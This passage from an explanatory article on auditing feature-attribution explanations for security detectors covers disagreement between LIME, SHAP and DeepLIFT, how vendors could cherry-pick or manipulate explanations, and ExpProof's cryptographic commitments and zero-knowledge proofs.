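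This result is harder to interpret than the one on repeatability, because replacing a feature with its average can break the protocol's rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues may therefore have evaluated protocol-aware explanations by the model's response to impossible traffic. They acknowledge that such replacements can be invalid, but they didn't check how many were.

Average agreement across configurations was only 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement is legitimate because the pairs include different models, which may rely on different features. But on NSL-KDD, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 for the same neural network. Protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had correlations above 0.9 on three datasets, but their agreement isn't independent corroboration because they share a model and a rule for choosing the reference input.

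The remaining tests gave mixed results. The researchers altered records to fool the neural network, repaired them to fit the rules, and compared the explanations before and after. Explanations from protocol-aware DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients changed least, with average similarities of 0.45 and 0.41. Protocol-aware LIME and SHAP did worse than their standard versions. In another test, the researchers retrained several classifiers on only the features that an explanation ranked highly. With protocol-aware SHAP, they dropped 85 per cent of the features and F1 fell by 0.7 points, while with protocol-aware LIME they dropped 84 per cent and F1 fell by 4.3 points.

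The audit didn't measure how often the standard methods query impossible inputs, although that is the problem it was meant to solve. It also changed LIME's sampling and its repair of invalid records at the same time, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. A repaired record follows the listed rules but may still be unlike any real traffic, and the researchers didn't test whether real packets could produce it. They also didn't test against attackers who adapt to the rules or target the explanations, or check whether analysts benefit. Because the paper leaves out the exact rules, data splits, seeds and results of individual runs, readers can't repeat the audit exactly or calculate margins of error.

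An auditor can change related values together when altering an input. For the clerk's session, a test that lowers the call rate to 6 a minute should also lower the total number of calls, if the model uses both. The auditor should log every altered input and report how many broke a rule.

### When methods disagree

*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on explanations in security, compared seven explanation methods on one suspicious sequence of ten events from a distributed file system. The detector, DeepLog, had an F1 of 94 per cent. Simple gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT gave the most weight to the first event, the receipt of a data block. Other methods counted the same event as evidence against an anomaly. Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion, which blanks out one event at a time, gave the most weight to an event recording that a process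 had ended.

A security expert with more than ten years of experience was surprised that so many methods had highlighted the first event, and thought none should have. The expert wanted confidence levels for the rankings, because it was hard to choose a method without them. The request is reasonable, although it comes from one expert looking at one sequence.

An organisation can partly meet it by repeating the calculation. Suppose the auditor draws a new set of 500 reference sessions 50 times, and the call rate ranks first in 36 of the attributions and the new device in the other 14. The record could then state that the call rate ranks first in 72 per cent of draws, and an operator would know not to give much weight to the difference between +2.1 and +1.9. This figure measures only how the ranking varies with the choice of reference sessions. It doesn't give the probability that the call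 rate is the true main reason, and another method might consistently rank the device first.

Bordt and colleagues argue that researchers can rule out explanation methods that ignore the model, but can't show which of two reasonable methods is "more correct". The auditor should therefore test the disagreement on the model itself rather than average the rankings or take a vote. If one method attributes the score to the new device and another to the call rate, the auditor can rerun the session with a known device, then with a normal call rate, and see how each change affects the score.

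Agreement with experts does not show that an explanation method is faithful to the model. Another expert whom Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues interviewed would explain a detector of malicious PDFs only with methods that ranked the average position of images as the top feature. That rule would select explanations that confirm what the expert already believes. If the model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation should contradict those beliefs. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Poster*, ask whether such odd results are the fault of the model or the explanation method, and an auditor can find out only by running tests on the model.

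A strange explanation helped Warnecke and colleagues find two problems that their PDF detector's 99 per cent accuracy had not revealed. The detector depended heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88 per cent of the malicious files and 6 per cent of the harmless ones, so an attacker might evade it just by avoiding JavaScript. It also used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with security and was probably a quirk of the training data.

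### Comparing explanations with outcomes

The last step brings in what investigators later established. They should reach their verdicts without seeing the explanations, or the comparison will be circular.

Of the 300 suspended sessions the organisation investigated, 13 were malicious and 287 were harmless. Suppose the new device was the top-ranked feature in 190 of the harmless sessions but only 3 of the malicious ones. The model then seems to give new devices too much weight, perhaps because the organisation has been replacing laptops. Even with only 13 malicious sessions, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The organisation could retrain the model or give it the equipment register as an input.

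A wrong decision doesn't count against its explanation, which may still be an accurate account of why the model made the mistake.

### Deliberate deception

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the auditor. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the party giving the explanation benefits if nobody can contest it. An internal audit of a SOC is partly cooperative, because the organisation wants to catch intruders. It becomes adversarial when a vendor defends a product, or when an employer may have used a forbidden input such as nationality.

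A dishonest organisation may not need to falsify anything, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for those predictions. An organisation could therefore pick whichever model's explanations looked more innocent. It has even more choice when the explanations are statements about what would have changed a decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such statements for each person in a small credit dataset.

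A developer can also build a model that gives innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. Slack and colleagues published such an attack on LIME and SHAP in 2020. Outside attackers may craft an input that changes the explanation but not the verdict, or the verdict but not the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues rated all six explanation methods they evaluated as weak on robustness, though they noted that these attacks are harder in security than with images because small changes can break a program.

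Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing explanations can at best show that the explanations are consistent with the decisions, and that testing the decisions directly is often better. They are right about questions such as whether the model uses nationality, which the auditor can test by changing that input and any others that reveal it. When there are hundreds of inputs, attributions are still useful for deciding which ones to test.

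Direct tests require access to the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* found that most checks of explanations do too. The paper adds that an explanation can match the model closely near one input and still mislead in another, targeted way. With access, the auditor can choose the method, seeds and reference data independently, which removes much of the organisation's freedom to pick a convenient explanation.

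An auditor who can only send queries could train a copy of the model on its answers and examine the copy instead. When Warnecke and colleagues tried this, about 70 per cent of the copy's top ten features matched the original's for an Android detector, and about 55 per cent for the PDF detector. Such a copy is too inaccurate to prove anything about a single decision, and a vendor's terms may forbid making one.

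### Committed models and proofs of explanation

An auditor with access to a model still needs to know whether that model made the decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or swap models after an audit.

A cryptographic commitment helps to prevent this. Like a sealed envelope, it fixes the contents without revealing them. The organisation could send the audit firm a commitment to model version 4.2 before putting that version into service. If the organisation later produced a different model, that model wouldn't match the commitment. The auditor also has to replay live decisions, because a commitment doesn't show that the organisation used the committed model.

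Some vendors will never let an auditor see their model. For such cases, Yadav and colleagues combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Their system, ExpProof, works as follows:

1. The owner commits to the model's weights. The model's general structure is public.
2. Someone submits an input and receives a prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof.
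3. The recipient checks the proof, which confirms that the owner computed both the prediction and the explanation correctly with the committed model.

LIME needs random variations of the input, and an owner could keep drawing new ones until the explanation looked harmless. In ExpProof, the owner commits to one random number in advance and the recipient supplies another. The two numbers together determine the variations, so neither side can choose them.

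Yadav and colleagues tested the system on income and credit data with 14 to 23 features, using small neural networks and forests of five or six trees. Generating a proof for standard LIME on the neural networks, with 300 variations, took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. The proof was 13 kilobytes and took 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that first searches for the nearest input with the opposite verdict took almost five minutes per proof.

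At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for an auditor's sample of 300 decisions would take 7.5 hours. Proofs for all 50,000 daily decisions would keep 52 such servers busy, so it makes more sense to commit to the model early and prove only the decisions that the auditor selects. Proofs for a detector with thousands of features could take far longer, and Yadav and colleagues didn't test one.

The proof software also can't handle ordinary decimal numbers. Rounding the neural networks' weights to four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about 1 per cent. If the live system ran the original model and the proof covered the rounded one, a session close to the threshold might get two different verdicts. The organisation would have to use the rounded model for its live decisions too.

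ExpProof guarantees that the owner followed the specified explanation procedure, but even with a correct proof, LIME can be unstable or query impossible inputs. An owner could also train a model to give explanations that look harmless. Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a separate proof of how the owner trained the model. Like a tamper-evident log, ExpProof doesn't show that the inputs were true.

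If the organisation runs the model itself, letting the auditor run the committed version in a controlled environment is cheaper and more informative than a proof. Proofs are more useful for scores bought from a vendor, such as the sign-in risk levels whose calculation Microsoft doesn't disclose, but only if the vendor agrees to produce the proofs.
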